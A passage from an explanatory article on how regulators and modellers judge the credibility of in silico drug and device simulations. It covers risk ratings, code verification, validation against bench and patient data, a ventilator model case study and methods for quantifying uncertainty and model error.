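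The small trial would reveal common side effects, so the company would depend less on the simulator to predict them. The trial would still have a 55% chance of missing a side effect that occurs in one patient in 100. It can also confirm that the simulator predicts blood levels correctly, but the company still relies on the exposure-response model to predict how well those levels control the tumour.

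The company could usefully scan the patients' tumours as well. But if the scans showed the drug controlling the tumour in 70% of the 60 patients, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 58% to 82%. If the old schedule controls 80% of tumours, the company still couldn't tell whether the new one was just as good or considerably worse. The scans might therefore reduce the simulator's influence to medium, but probably not to low.

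A model poses less risk when later studies would detect its errors. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* rates a model for new tuberculosis treatments as low in influence, medium in decision consequence and medium-low in overall risk. The model helps to choose a dose, but later clinical studies mainly determine the choice and would detect a badly wrong one. A trial of 60 patients cannot be relied on to detect a serious error about tumour control. A large randomised trial could, but the simulator would then be informing a test instead of replacing part of it.

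*Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models* gives the use of limited early-trial data to predict a drug's safety and effectiveness as an example of high model risk. The cancer drug has much better data, from a large trial, which should make the simulator easier to build and check. But none of those data come from people dosed every six weeks, so the simulator's influence remains high.

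Model impact depends on what regulators already accept for changes of this kind. They evidently consider dosing a natural subject for modelling. ICH, the international council behind the M15 guideline, uses a dosing change as the worked example in its official training, where a company wants to add a fixed dose for everyone to a drug dosed by body weight (*Module 1*, 2026). A well-chosen fixed dose may keep most patients within the range of blood levels that earlier patients had. The six-week schedule, by contrast, raises the peak level by a third and reduces the lowest level by a third, so the simulator has to predict further beyond its data.

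### How much is enough?

Other people could rate the six-week schedule differently. The company might argue that the consequence for tumour control is only medium, because doctors scan patients regularly and could return them to the old schedule at the first sign of growth. A critic might reply that once a tumour has started growing, it may no longer respond. Under M15, the company should consider how likely the harm is, but nobody has measured this because nobody has tried the schedule.

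The main objection to the method is that the ratings look like measurements but rest on judgement, and no document specifies how much credibility is enough for a given rating. *Verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of finite element analysis results*, a study of screws used in spinal surgery, rates model influence as medium because the simulation was "a moderate factor in the decision", which does little more than repeat the rating. The rib-plate researchers also chose their levels using what they called professional judgement.

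The company that wants to use the model proposes the ratings. The last entry in M15's table, on whether the results count as evidence, also records the conclusion of the company's own team. Regulators can disagree with the company, but they may also disagree with one another. *Scoping review of the role of pharmacometrics in model-informed drug development* reports that agencies, and even divisions within one agency, differ in their confidence in models and in how much risk they tolerate. According to the review, M15 should bring them closer over time.

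In silico trials are particularly hard to rate because, as *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* points out, one simulated trial may inform several decisions. It might help a company settle a design, reduce the number of patients in a real trial and decide which patients to exclude. A mistake would have different consequences in each case.

Regulators acknowledge that judgement is involved. Brent Craven, a senior science adviser at the FDA, told the agency's briefing that justifying the amount of checking is "somewhat subjective sometimes", and that even the ASME standard provides no way to quantify the final credibility. The FDA leaves the required level to be decided case by case because its guidance covers every kind of mechanistic model, device and application. A 10% error may be harmless in one implant and dangerous in another, so a single limit would be too strict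 for some devices and too lax for others. M15 is also general because it has to suit many modelling methods.

This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but a weaker one against thresholds for narrow, common uses, such as predicting fatigue in one type of stent, where reviewers see similar models repeatedly. Published examples would also help. Pathmanathan said in 2024 that his office hoped to produce public examples of the device guidance in use, and the training on M15 now includes one completed table.

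*Application of Mechanistic Modeling to Support Dose‐Relevant Decision Making*, a review of dosing models for a cancer treatment made from engineered immune cells, recommends that modellers state the context of use and model influence explicitly. However, it adds that doing so would not by itself make the predictions more accurate or persuade a regulator to accept them.

Because the FDA leaves the level open, it has not ruled out approving even the riskiest devices on a model alone. A listener at the briefing asked whether a company could do this for a class III device, such as a heart valve or pacemaker, if a clinical trial was impractical. "In theory, absolutely," Donaldson replied, but he called it "a hard road to travel", since influence and consequence would both be at or near their maximum. He thought a company would find it easier to combine real clinical data with simulated patients.

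## How is a model tested against reality?

A model's prediction can be wrong because the computer solved the equations badly or because the equations describe the world badly. Verification is the check for the first kind of error, and validation is the check for the second. Engineers should do verification first, because a numerical mistake can hide a fault in the equations.

### Checking the code and the numbers

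In verification, programmers first check that the software runs properly and gives the same results every time on a given computer. They then run it on problems with known answers. Textbook problems, such as smooth flow through a straight pipe, have exact solutions but are so simple that they test only a small part of the code.

A more general technique is to work backwards from a chosen answer. For example, the equation for a drug leaving the blood is d*C*/d*t* = −*kC*. A programmer might choose *C* = *t*², which does not solve it. She works out that adding 2*t* + *kt*² to the right-hand side would make *t*² a solution, puts that term into the program, and checks that the program returns *t*². A wrong answer reveals a bug, even though no drug behaves this way.

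This technique works only if the programmer knows exactly which equations the program solves. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* points out that commercial software sometimes uses proprietary equations. The technique also doesn't apply to a purely learned model, which solves no physical equations.

A program without bugs still gives approximate answers. To calculate how an implant bends, a computer divides the metal into a grid of small pieces, and a coarser grid usually gives a larger error. Engineers estimate this error by repeating the calculation on finer grids.

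Suppose a program calculates the force needed to bend an implant by one millimetre. It gives 132 newtons on a coarse grid, 108 on a grid twice as fine, and 102 on one twice as fine again. The first refinement changed the answer by 24 and the second by 6, a quarter as much. The order of convergence, *p*, measures how quickly the error shrinks:

*p* = log₂(24/6) = 2

In second-order convergence, halving the spacing of the grid divides the error by 2², or four. If the pattern continues, the next changes will be 1.5, 0.375 and so on, which add up to 2. The answer is therefore heading for

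102 − 6/(2² − 1) = 100

and the finest grid still has an error of about 2%.

Engineers need three grids because two would show that the answer was changing but not how quickly the changes were shrinking. That rate is also a check on the program. If the program uses a second-order method but halving the grid spacing only halves the change, either the program has a bug or the grids are still too coarse for the extrapolation to work.

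Suppose a bench test measures the force as 107 newtons. An engineer who had stopped at the second grid would report 108 and conclude that the model was accurate to within 1%. But the equations predict 100, about 7% too low. The numerical error happened to nearly cancel the error in the equations, but for an implant of a different shape the two might add up.

### Choosing what to compare the model with

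Modellers can get independent data for validation by holding some back from tuning. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes how one team did this with models of seven patients' hearts. During a procedure, doctors stimulated each heart with two patterns of electrical pulses. The team tuned each patient's model using the heart's response to one pattern, then tested it against the response to the other. Modellers often can't do this because they have used all of a patient's data for tuning.

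Engineers test a model against real-world data, called the comparator. Bench tests give the cleanest comparison and can even reproduce some of a patient's anatomy. One team modeled blood flow in a patient's aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, and tested the model against flow measured in a glass copy of that patient's arteries. But glass doesn't stretch or heal, so for some questions engineers have to use animals or patients, in whom they can measure less.

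When virtual patients do not represent particular people, modellers can only compare them with real patients as a group. In one heart study with 24 virtual patients and 17 real ones, the virtual group's results mostly fell within the range of statistical uncertainty for the real group. With so few real patients, that range may be wide enough for a mediocre model to pass.

Mismatches between groups are also hard to interpret. If the averages differ, the model may be wrong, but two hospitals running the same study would also get somewhat different averages. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that virtual patients often vary less than real ones. They suggest that such a group might be good enough for designing a trial but not for replacing one. Virtual patients can also vary too much, usually because modellers have independently chosen characteristics that go together in real people. Some of the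 resulting patients could not exist, which may be acceptable in a safety test, where the aim is to try extreme cases.

Even if both the average and the spread match, errors in different parts of the model may have cancelled out. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore recommend group comparisons only as a supplement to testing each part of the model.

### How large a difference is too large?

A prediction never matches a measurement exactly, so engineers need to know whether the difference is larger than they should expect from known sources of uncertainty. The usual method comes from ASME V&V 20, an earlier standard for models of fluid flow and heat transfer. The comparison error *E* is the simulated value *S* minus the measured value *D*:

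*E* = *S* − *D*

Engineers compare *E* with the combined uncertainty, *u*, from three sources: numerical error, the model's inputs and the measurement. If the three are independent, then

*u* = √(*u*²(numerical) + *u*²(input) + *u*²(measurement))

For the implant, *S* is 100 newtons after extrapolation. The engineers allow a numerical uncertainty of 2, the size of the correction they made to the result from the finest grid. They know the metal's stiffness and thickness only approximately, which adds an input uncertainty of 3. Suppose this time the bench test gives 94 newtons, with a measurement uncertainty of 2. Then *E* is 6, and *u* is √(4 + 9 + 4), or about 4.1.

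The difference is larger than the combined uncertainty, so the equations probably overestimate the force. Their error is roughly 6 ± 4.1 newtons, or between 1.9 and 10.1. But if each uncertainty is one standard deviation, that range has only about a 68% chance of containing the true error. The 95% range is twice as wide, from −2.2 to 14.2 newtons, and includes zero, so the engineers can't be sure that the equations are wrong.

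However, a difference smaller than *u* doesn't show that a model is accurate, because less precise measurements also make *u* larger. If the measurement uncertainty were 10 instead of 2, *u* would rise to 10.6, and a difference of 6 would be smaller than *u* even though the model was no more accurate.

The company therefore also needs an acceptance limit, which it should set before the test and base on the decision at hand. Suppose an error of up to 10 newtons would be harmless. The error could plausibly be as large as 14 newtons after the careful experiment and 27 newtons after the careless one, so neither experiment shows that the model is good enough. If the company must show that the whole plausible range lies within the limit, a poor experiment makes the model harder to accept.

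### What each kind of evidence can show

The FDA doesn't rank the eight kinds of evidence in its device guidance, but they support quite different conclusions:

| Category | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | The program correctly solves problems with known answers | Whether its equations describe the real device or patient |
| 2. Calibration | The model can fit the data used to tune it | Whether it can predict anything else |
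| 3. Bench-test validation | The model is accurate under controlled conditions | Whether it is accurate inside a living body |
| 4. In vivo validation | The model is accurate for particular animals or patients | Whether it is accurate for patients unlike them |
| 5. Population-based validation | Virtual patients resemble real ones as a group | Whether the prediction for any one patient is right |
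| 6. Emergent behaviour | The model reproduces a known effect that nobody programmed into it | How accurate its numbers are |
| 7. Plausibility | The assumptions agree with established science | Whether the predictions are right |
| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty quantification in the conditions of use | How much numerical error and uncertain inputs affect the simulations used for the decision | Whether the equations are right |

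Calibration is the easiest of these to mistake for validation, because both produce a graph of predictions lying close to data. Suppose the cancer drug's trial of three-weekly dosing recorded only the average concentration in each patient's blood. A model in which each dose raises the concentration by 1 unit, with a half-life of three weeks, gives an average of 1.44. So does a model in which each dose raises it by 2 units, with a half-life of a week and a half. Both fit the data perfectly. But for the six-week schedule at twice the dose, the first model predicts a low point of 0.67 and the second predicts 0.27. A few blood samples taken just before a dose would show which model was wrong, even on the three-weekly schedule, where the models predict low points of 1 and 0.67.

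Engineers can tune a model of an implant until it gives the right bending force for the whole implant, but it may still give the wrong stress at the corner where a crack would start. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* recommends calibrating a model on the quantity that matters for the decision. Validation matters even more when that quantity is hard to measure, such as turbulence in blood flowing through a complex device.

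Emergent behaviour that surprises the modellers is more persuasive than a good fit to data. But modellers usually know which effects a good model should produce, and they may have adjusted the model until those effects appeared.

### From the conditions tested to the conditions of use

A model that has passed its validation tests is accurate under the conditions of those tests. To assess applicability, engineers list how those conditions differ from the conditions of use, which may include differences in the patients, the loads, the length of time or the quantity predicted. For each difference, they either explain why it doesn't matter or run another test.

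A model is hardest to test against reality when the intervention is new. A good trial in patients would provide the data to test the model, but it would also make the model's prediction unnecessary. Modellers can test a new device on the bench and check a model of the patient against data from people without the device, but these tests leave out how the device and the body affect each other.

They may also need a model that converts a physical result into one that patients care about, such as turning the movement of an implanted wire into a risk of complications. Validating that model takes data from patients other than those used to build it. Pathmanathan and colleagues knew of no one who had validated such a model against independent data, or had done so for a model of the doctor's decisions, such as where to place an implant.

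*Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* proposes collecting the missing data in stages. A company would plan its animal studies and first small human trials so that they also tested parts of the model. It could then check the full simulation against a later feasibility study or the first part of the main trial. The plan is sensible, but under it the model can replace only the later tests, and only after the earlier ones have gone well.

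Old data sometimes cover more of a new intervention than they seem to. On the cancer drug's three-week schedule, the drug level in a patient who clears it quickly, with a half-life of about 2.3 weeks, falls to 0.67, the same low point the typical patient would have on the new six-week schedule. In a patient who clears it slowly, with a half-life of about 4.4 weeks, the level peaks at 2.67, which is also the typical patient's peak on the new schedule. The company can therefore check whether tumours grew in patients who clear the drug quickly and whether side effects were worse in those who clear it slowly.

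No patient in the old trial had both the peak and the low point that the new schedule would produce. Each old dose raises the drug concentration by 1 unit, so the peak is always 1 unit above the low point, however fast the patient clears the drug. On the new schedule, the gap is always 2 units. Patients who clear the drug quickly may also be sicker, in which case their tumours could grow faster for reasons unrelated to the low point. The old trial can therefore make the simulator more credible, but it can't directly test the new schedule.

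### A model of a patient on a ventilator

Few models have been through all of these checks. According to the FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program*, many existing models have never been rigorously evaluated, and good human data for testing them are scarce. One serious attempt is *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues, July 2026), which assessed a mechanistic model of an adult patient connected to a ventilator.

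Patients on a ventilator often need weaning, which means gradually reducing the machine's support until they can breathe alone. Some ventilators have software that does this automatically. It measures how fast the patient breathes, the volume of each breath and the carbon dioxide at the end of each breath, then adjusts the pressure. The researchers want to test such software on virtual patients before using it on real ones. Their example is based on public descriptions of SmartCare/PS, a system that hospitals have used for more than two decades.

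The model would serve as an alternative to animal tests. The researchers rated its influence as medium because bench tests and clinical studies would also inform the decision. They rated the decision consequence as low because alarms, doctors and later studies should catch a mistake. These ratings gave a medium-low model risk and fairly modest targets. The low consequence rating is debatable, because if the simulation missed a dangerous fault and nobody ran an animal study, the first patients in a trial would depend on those other safeguards.

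The researchers would accept a result if it fell within a 90% confidence interval for the comparator or if its average error was at most 10%. Where neither criterion applied, they would accept "a well-reasoned justification", a much easier standard to meet.

#### Comparisons with published data

Five tests compared the model with published data, and it passed all five. It correctly predicted how oxygen and carbon dioxide in the lungs change with the amount of air breathed, and how oxygen in the blood falls when some blood bypasses the working parts of the lung. Its responses to changes in blood gases and to different levels of ventilator support were within 10% of published values. Its prediction of how often patient and ventilator were out of sync was within 5%.

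Some of these data were not fully independent of the model. Hennigs and colleagues compared the model's response to blood gases with data from two studies, published in 1972 and 1973, that they also cite as the source of its equation for breathing rate, so that test may be closer to calibration than to validation. The first two tests used a physiology textbook that had also supplied several of the model's standard values, such as the volume of air left in the lungs after a normal breath.

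#### Predictions for four patients

The strongest test used recordings from four patients in Kiel, Germany, whose ventilators were running SmartCare/PS. The researchers tuned the model to one part of each patient's recording, fixed its settings, and predicted lung volume and exhaled carbon dioxide in a later part. The errors in lung volume were as follows, with the last column calculated from each patient's usual breath:

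| Patient | Conditions during the prediction | Typical error | Share of one breath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ventilator's baseline pressure was lowered | 118 mL | 15% |
| 2 | Steady, for nearly eight minutes | 81 mL | 10% |
| 3 | Reference case | 42 mL | 6% |
| 4 | A disturbance in the carbon dioxide reading | 21 mL | 7% |

Tuning reduced the error. For patient 3, the untuned model had a typical error of 131 mL over the same period. After tuning, the error was no larger in the later part of the recording than in the part used for tuning, so the model had not just fitted the data it was tuned on.

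Patient 1 is the most informative because the ventilator's settings changed during the prediction. The model's *R*² for lung volume, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.936 during tuning to 0.811, and the typical error nearly doubled, from 64 to 118 mL. The researchers put much of this down to the data. They calculated lung volume from airflow rather than measuring it directly, using a correction for leaks that a sudden change in pressure can upset. Predictions of airflow and carbon dioxide remained good, which supports their explanation. They also attribute the mismatch in patient 4's carbon dioxide to a probable measurement fault.

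Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results. Estimating the measurement uncertainty beforehand, as in the formula for *E*, would have shown how much of the mismatch could be due to measurement error. Percentage errors become meaningless when a signal such as exhaled carbon dioxide approaches zero, so the researchers used *R*² and absolute errors for this test instead of the 10% limit. They argued that the results were accurate enough for early testing.

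The four recordings also left out much of what matters in weaning. The researchers fed the model the recorded airway pressure, which already reflects when each breath began and ended, so the test covered the lungs and gas exchange but not how a patient's own breathing responds to less support. They tested that response only against published data, although their uncertainty analysis found that the predicted breathing rate varied considerably with the model's inputs. The longest prediction spanned about eight minutes, while weaning can take days.

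#### Scores and unfinished work

The researchers also offered two kinds of indirect evidence. Experts agreed that the model responded sensibly to changes in its inputs, and its simulated lungs trapped air when breathing was fast and the airways were narrow, as happens in real patients, although nobody had programmed the model to do so.

Hennigs and colleagues then scored each test on several criteria, from 1 for weak to 4 for very good. Plausibility scored highest, at 3.29. The test on the four patients scored lowest, at 1.58, partly because there were so few of them. For applicability, the researchers averaged the scores for four kinds of evidence. Calibration and plausibility each scored 3.0, while population-based validation and emergent behaviour each scored 2.0. The average of 2.5 counts as "good" on their scale, but the comparisons with population data alone would have been only "moderate".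 An unweighted average lets a good fit and sensible assumptions make up for limited validation. The researchers acknowledge that such scores are subjective and say they relied on an overall judgement.

The most serious gap is in verification. The researchers had made basic checks, such as whether the units were consistent, but had not finished reviewing the code or testing whether smaller time steps changed the answers. They say they must finish this work and then re-evaluate all the validation results, and that the work must be complete before anyone uses the model in a regulatory submission. Until then, a good match could result from two errors cancelling out, as with the implant on the second grid.

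They concluded that the model was fit for early, medium-low-risk tests of weaning software, provided that work was done. The evidence supports using the model to find faults more than to rule them out. If a virtual patient gets into trouble, engineers can look for the cause and try to reproduce the problem on the bench. If none does, the software may be safe, or the model may lack whatever would have caused the trouble. A company that wanted to skip an animal study would be relying on the absence of trouble in virtual patients.

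The researchers have not yet run the simulated trial. SmartCare/PS has already been tested in real trials, so they could check whether the virtual patients reproduce the published results. A match would be useful evidence, but the researchers already know those results. Predicting the outcome of a trial of new weaning software before it began would be a harder test.

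## How is uncertainty measured and carried into the decision?

A prediction about a patient can be wrong because patients differ from one another, or because nobody knows enough about patients in general. More research can add to that knowledge, but it can only describe the differences between patients, not remove them. A decision-maker needs to know how much of a prediction's uncertainty comes from each source.

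### Variation between patients and lack of knowledge

Suppose a simulator predicts a 5% risk of severe side effects from a new drug that 1,000 people are about to take. The figure could mean that one person in 20 has a gene that makes the drug dangerous. In that case, about 50 people would be harmed, and a genetic test could identify them beforehand. But the figure could also mean that the modellers see a 5% chance that the drug harms all 1,000 people and a 95% chance that it harms nobody. A genetic test would then be useless, but trying the drug on a few people first would show whether it is harmful.

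The expected number of victims is 50 in both cases, so an average doesn't show the difference. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a European Food Safety Authority document, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) tell risk assessors to distinguish the two because they have different implications for managing risk.

Modellers often merge differences between individuals with uncertainty about the model's parameters. *A physiologically based pharmacokinetic model to optimize the dosage regimen*, a study of an antibiotic for pigs, used one set of random draws for both, with assumed default spreads of 20% or 30%. A wide range in the results could therefore mean that pigs differ a lot or that the researchers knew little about them.

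### Where the uncertainty comes from

There are four main sources:

- **Inputs** are the conditions fed into the model, such as a patient's weight or the load on an implant.
- **Parameters** are constants in the equations, such as a drug's half-life, which modellers usually estimate from data.
- **Numerical error** comes from solving the equations approximately.
- **Model form** means the equations themselves, which may leave something out or describe it wrongly.

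*Virtual Theranostic Trials* (Uribe, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on simulated trials of radioactive cancer drugs, calls for "uncertainty budgets" that list sources of uncertainty. These would include differences in how hospitals take and process scans, missing scans, and errors in lining up one scan with the next. Modellers would then carry these uncertainties through to the decision about the dose.

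### Random sampling in two loops

Modellers usually carry uncertainty through a model with Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws random values for the inputs and parameters, runs the model, records the result and repeats this many times. To separate the effects of variation from those of ignorance, modellers put one loop of draws inside another.

On the six-week schedule, the cancer drug's level falls to a low of 0.29 in a patient for whom its half-life is two weeks. Suppose tumours start to grow below that level. The half-life averages three weeks across patients, with a standard deviation of half a week. The company estimated that average from a small study, so the estimate has its own standard deviation of a quarter of a week.

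The outer loop draws one possible value for the average, say 2.8 weeks. The inner loop then draws 2,000 virtual patients around that average and counts those whose low point falls below 0.29, which would be about 5.5% of them. The outer loop draws another average, and the process repeats. *Dissipation and Residue of Metalaxyl-M and Azoxystrobin in Scallions*, a study of pesticide residues, ran the outer loop 500 times with 2,000 inner draws each time, for a million inner draws.

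For the cancer drug, the middle estimate is that 2.3% of patients would get too little, with a 95% range from 0.1% to 15%. A single loop that mixed everything together would give only one figure, 3.7%. If the company had decided to accept up to 5%, it would go ahead based on that figure, without knowing that there is a 24% chance the true share is above 5%.

A simpler approach than two loops is to run the model several times, including different sources of uncertainty each time. *Uncertainty assessment of proarrhythmia predictions derived from multi-level in silico models*, a study of drugs that may disturb the heart's rhythm, ran simulations with experimental variability alone, with differences between people alone, and with both.

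### Which input matters most

Sensitivity analysis divides the uncertainty in a prediction among its causes. Suppose engineers predict an implant's safety factor, its strength divided by the stress it will face. Below 1, it breaks. They predict 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Uncertainty about the load would by itself give a standard deviation of 0.08, and uncertainty about the metal's strength would give 0.06. Standard deviations don't add up, but their squares, the variances, do if the causes are independent:

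0.08² + 0.06² = 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.0100 = 0.10²

The load therefore accounts for 64% of the variance and the strength for 36%. Halving the uncertainty about the load would cut the total standard deviation to 0.072, while doing the same for the strength would cut it only to 0.085, so the company should measure loads first.

In a more complicated model, the share of an input *X* in the variance of the output *Y* is

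*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

To calculate the share for *X*, the computer holds *X* at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of *X*. The more the average changes, the larger the share. If inputs interact, as when a heavy load matters more in a thin implant, the shares add up to less than 1, and the rest comes from the interactions.

The FDA's text of M15 gives sensitivity analysis as an example of how to assess a model's robustness, and states that simulations should account for uncertainty in both parameters and assumptions. Uncertainty in assumptions is harder to account for. If the model's equations are wrong and nobody varies them, the sensitivity analysis will attribute none of the uncertainty in the results to that error.

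### A term for the model's own error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to include this error. In its simplest form:

measurement = model(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + noise

Here *x* stands for the conditions, such as the dose, and *θ* for the parameters. *δ*(*x*) is the discrepancy, the systematic model error that remains even with the best parameters. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise, which varies from one measurement to the next, but not the discrepancy. Since *δ* is unknown, the method treats it as a smooth curve, assigns probabilities to the possible curves, and estimates it together with the parameters.

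O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, showed what happens without this term, using an imaginary machine that turns effort *x* into work. The model says that work is *βx*. The true value of *β* is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*). With effort between 0.1 and 4, fitting the model to noisy measurements gave these results:

| Number of measurements | Estimate of *β* | Standard deviation |
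|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

More data reduced the uncertainty in the estimate but did not make it more accurate. The model's prediction error also grows outside the range of the data. With *β* at 0.565, the model overestimates the work by 4% at an effort of 4, by 13% at 6 and by 74% at 20.

### Wrong parameters or a wrong model?

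Including *δ* avoids this false certainty, but for any value of *β*, some curve *δ* makes the sum match reality exactly. If *β* is 0.65, *δ* represents friction, but a different curve fits just as well if *β* is 0.5. Unlimited data would show how the machine behaves between 0.1 and 4, but not which part of that behaviour to attribute to *β*. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the modellers' initial assumptions about *δ* can therefore keep affecting the estimated parameters however much data they collect.

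This matters little for predictions inside the range of the data, because they depend only on the sum. In O'Hagan's example, those predictions improved as data accumulated. Outside the range, the data contain no information about *δ*, so the prediction depends on the model and its doubtful parameters. In the same example, extra measurements below 4 did not help to predict the work at 6.

The cancer drug has the same problem. Everyone in the old trial received the same dose at the same interval, so a patient's half-life determined both the average and the minimum drug concentration. Suppose the drug controlled tumours in 80% of patients with a half-life of three weeks and in 70% of those with a half-life of 2.3 weeks. A model that explains the difference by the second group's lower average would fit the trial perfectly, and so would one that explains it by the group's lower minimum.

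On the six-week schedule, the typical patient has the same average drug level as before, but the low point falls to what the faster patients had on the old schedule. The first model therefore predicts that the drug will still control 80% of typical patients' tumours, while the second predicts 70%. Data from patients on a different dose or interval could show which model is right, but more data from the old schedule could not, however many patients were added. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists data from several operating conditions among the ways to separate parameters from model error.

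#### A heart model that passed its validation

Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, showed how badly this can go. They generated data from one published model of a human heart cell, which they treated as the truth, and fitted a second, closely related model to those data by adjusting the strength of eight electrical currents. The fit was excellent at one beat per second. The second model also passed a validation test, which was to predict the cell's behaviour at two beats per second.

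The researchers then simulated a drug that blocks 75% of one potassium current. The drug slightly lengthened each electrical pulse in the "true" model, but in the fitted model the cell failed to reset after a pulse. To measure the uncertainty, they drew 200 sets of plausible parameters, and the 200 predictions were indistinguishable by eye. None of the fitted currents was close to its true strength, so their errors had probably cancelled out until the drug blocked most of one current.

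The ground truth in this experiment was a simulation, so the researchers could know that the parameters were wrong. A real heart cell would probably be harder to model, because here the second model included every current in the first. Lei and colleagues recommend validating against data that are far from the fitting data and as close as possible to the intended use.

#### Detecting and limiting the error

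One warning sign is that the residuals, the differences between data and predictions, vary smoothly with the conditions instead of scattering at random. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when this happens.

A parameter estimate that changes when it shouldn't can also be a sign that the model is wrong. In *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025) simulated two dishes of identical cells growing back after a scratch. The true growth rate was 1 per day in both, and the dishes differed only in how the cells were laid out at the start. A standard growth equation that ignored the layout gave a rate of 0.693 for one dish, with a 95% range of 0.689 to 0.697, and 0.913 for the other. A biologist could easily have concluded that the cells were different.

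When the researchers replaced part of the equation with an unknown curve, the estimate for the first dish became 0.998, with a range of 0.909 to 1.054. This range is about 16 times as wide as before, but it contains the right answer.

Knowledge about the error also helps. For his machine, O'Hagan suggested telling the method that friction losses are zero at zero effort and increase with effort. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, instead assume by default that the error averages zero over the range of the data when the parameters are right. In one simulated test, the true parameter was 2.5 and the allowed range was 1.5 to 3.5. The Kennedy–O'Hagan estimate was off by about 0.5, hardly better than a random pick from that range, while the new method's estimate was off by about 0.01. The new method also predicted more accurately outside the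 range of the data than a simpler method that picks the parameter that best fits the data.

The default assumption was exactly true in that test. The new method also did well in another test where the assumption was false. But a company extrapolating to an untried treatment can't check such an assumption in advance. *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models*, a review of heart models, found no obvious way to forecast model error in new situations.

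### What a systematic error does to a safety factor

The implant's predicted safety factor was 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which puts the prediction three standard deviations above the breaking point of 1. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of a value below 1 is 0.13%. But if the model overestimates the safety factor by 0.15, the curve should be centred on 1.15, which is one and a half standard deviations above 1. The chance of a value below 1 is then 6.7%, about 50 times as high.

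| Assumption about the model | Centre | Standard deviation | Chance of falling below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No systematic error | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.13% |
| Overestimates by 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.10 | 6.7% |
| Systematic error of unknown size and direction, standard deviation 0.15 | 1.30 | 0.18 | 4.8% |
| No systematic error, inputs known twice as well | 1.30 | 0.05 | One in a billion |

If the company has agreed to accept a chance of at most 1%, whether the implant is acceptable depends on the undetected systematic error. Measuring the inputs better doesn't solve this. If the model still overestimates by 0.15 in the last row, the real chance is 0.13%, more than a million times the calculated one.

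A bench test might not reveal the error either. If the comparison between model and test has a combined uncertainty of 0.10, an error of 0.15 is too small to be statistically significant.

The third row represents the uncertainty more realistically. Benford and colleagues point out that no model is entirely correct, so experts should judge how far a model's result might be from the real value, rather than whether the model is right. The engineers could base that judgement on how far the model's earlier predictions for similar implants differed from test results. With a standard deviation of 0.15, model error accounts for 69% of the total variance, so the company should pay for tests that would expose that error before it measures more loads.

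If the whole spread behind the 4.8% came from differences between patients, about one implant in 20 would break. But model error affects every implant of the design, which means that much of the 4.8% is the chance that the design is too weak for a large share of patients. If experts can't put a number on some source of uncertainty, Benford and colleagues want them to say that the result depends on an assumption about it, and to avoid words such as "negligible", which imply that the risk is acceptable. They think assessors should describe the uncertainty and leave decision-makers to decide what to do about it.

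### Intervals for learned models

A purely learned model may have millions of parameters with no physical meaning, so modellers can't easily assign each one a plausible range. Conformal prediction avoids the problem by measuring the model's errors directly.

Suppose a learned model predicts drug levels in the blood. The modellers test it on 99 patients whose data they did not use for training and record the size of each error. The 90th smallest error is, say, 0.2 units. For the next patient, they report the prediction plus or minus 0.2. If that patient resembles the other 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing her true level.

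This works for any model and any distribution of errors. It also offers some protection against overfitting, which the FDA's text of M15 calls a typical problem of machine learning. A model that has merely memorised its training data will make large errors on the 99 new patients, so its intervals will be wide.

However, the 90% is an average over all patients. Among 900 robust patients and 100 frail ones, the intervals could be right for 95% of the robust patients and only 45% of the frail ones, which averages to 90%. Modellers can calculate separate intervals for each group, but only if they know which groups to separate and have enough patients in each.

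The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that the new patient could swap places with any of the 99 without changing the probabilities. A new treatment can easily break this assumption. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero under the old schedule, so that a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. If the model's predictions for the new schedule are too high by one standard deviation, the interval contains the true value only 74% of the time, and if they are too high by two, only 36%. The interval is as wide as before, so the doctor can't tell from its width that it has become less reliable.

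Statisticians have developed corrections for some of these cases. If the new patients are frailer on average, modellers can give more weight to the frail patients among the 99. They can also widen the intervals once real results fall outside them too often. But if none of the 99 took the drug every six weeks, no weighting can show how the model performs on that schedule, and widening the intervals this way requires first giving patients the new schedule and waiting for their results.

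## Where has simulation already replaced a test, and where has it misled?

Regulators have accepted simulations in place of temperature measurements inside patients with implants, animal tests of insulin-dosing software, trials of longer gaps between doses of cancer drugs, and some studies of drug interactions. In each case they used the model to answer a narrow question about a product scientists already understood fairly well. The best-known failure, the use of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, began with a similar kind of model, but doctors relied on it to answer a much broader question.

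### Insulin software without animal tests

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. In an artificial pancreas, a sensor measures their glucose every few minutes, software works out the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so developers used to test new software on animals before testing it on people.

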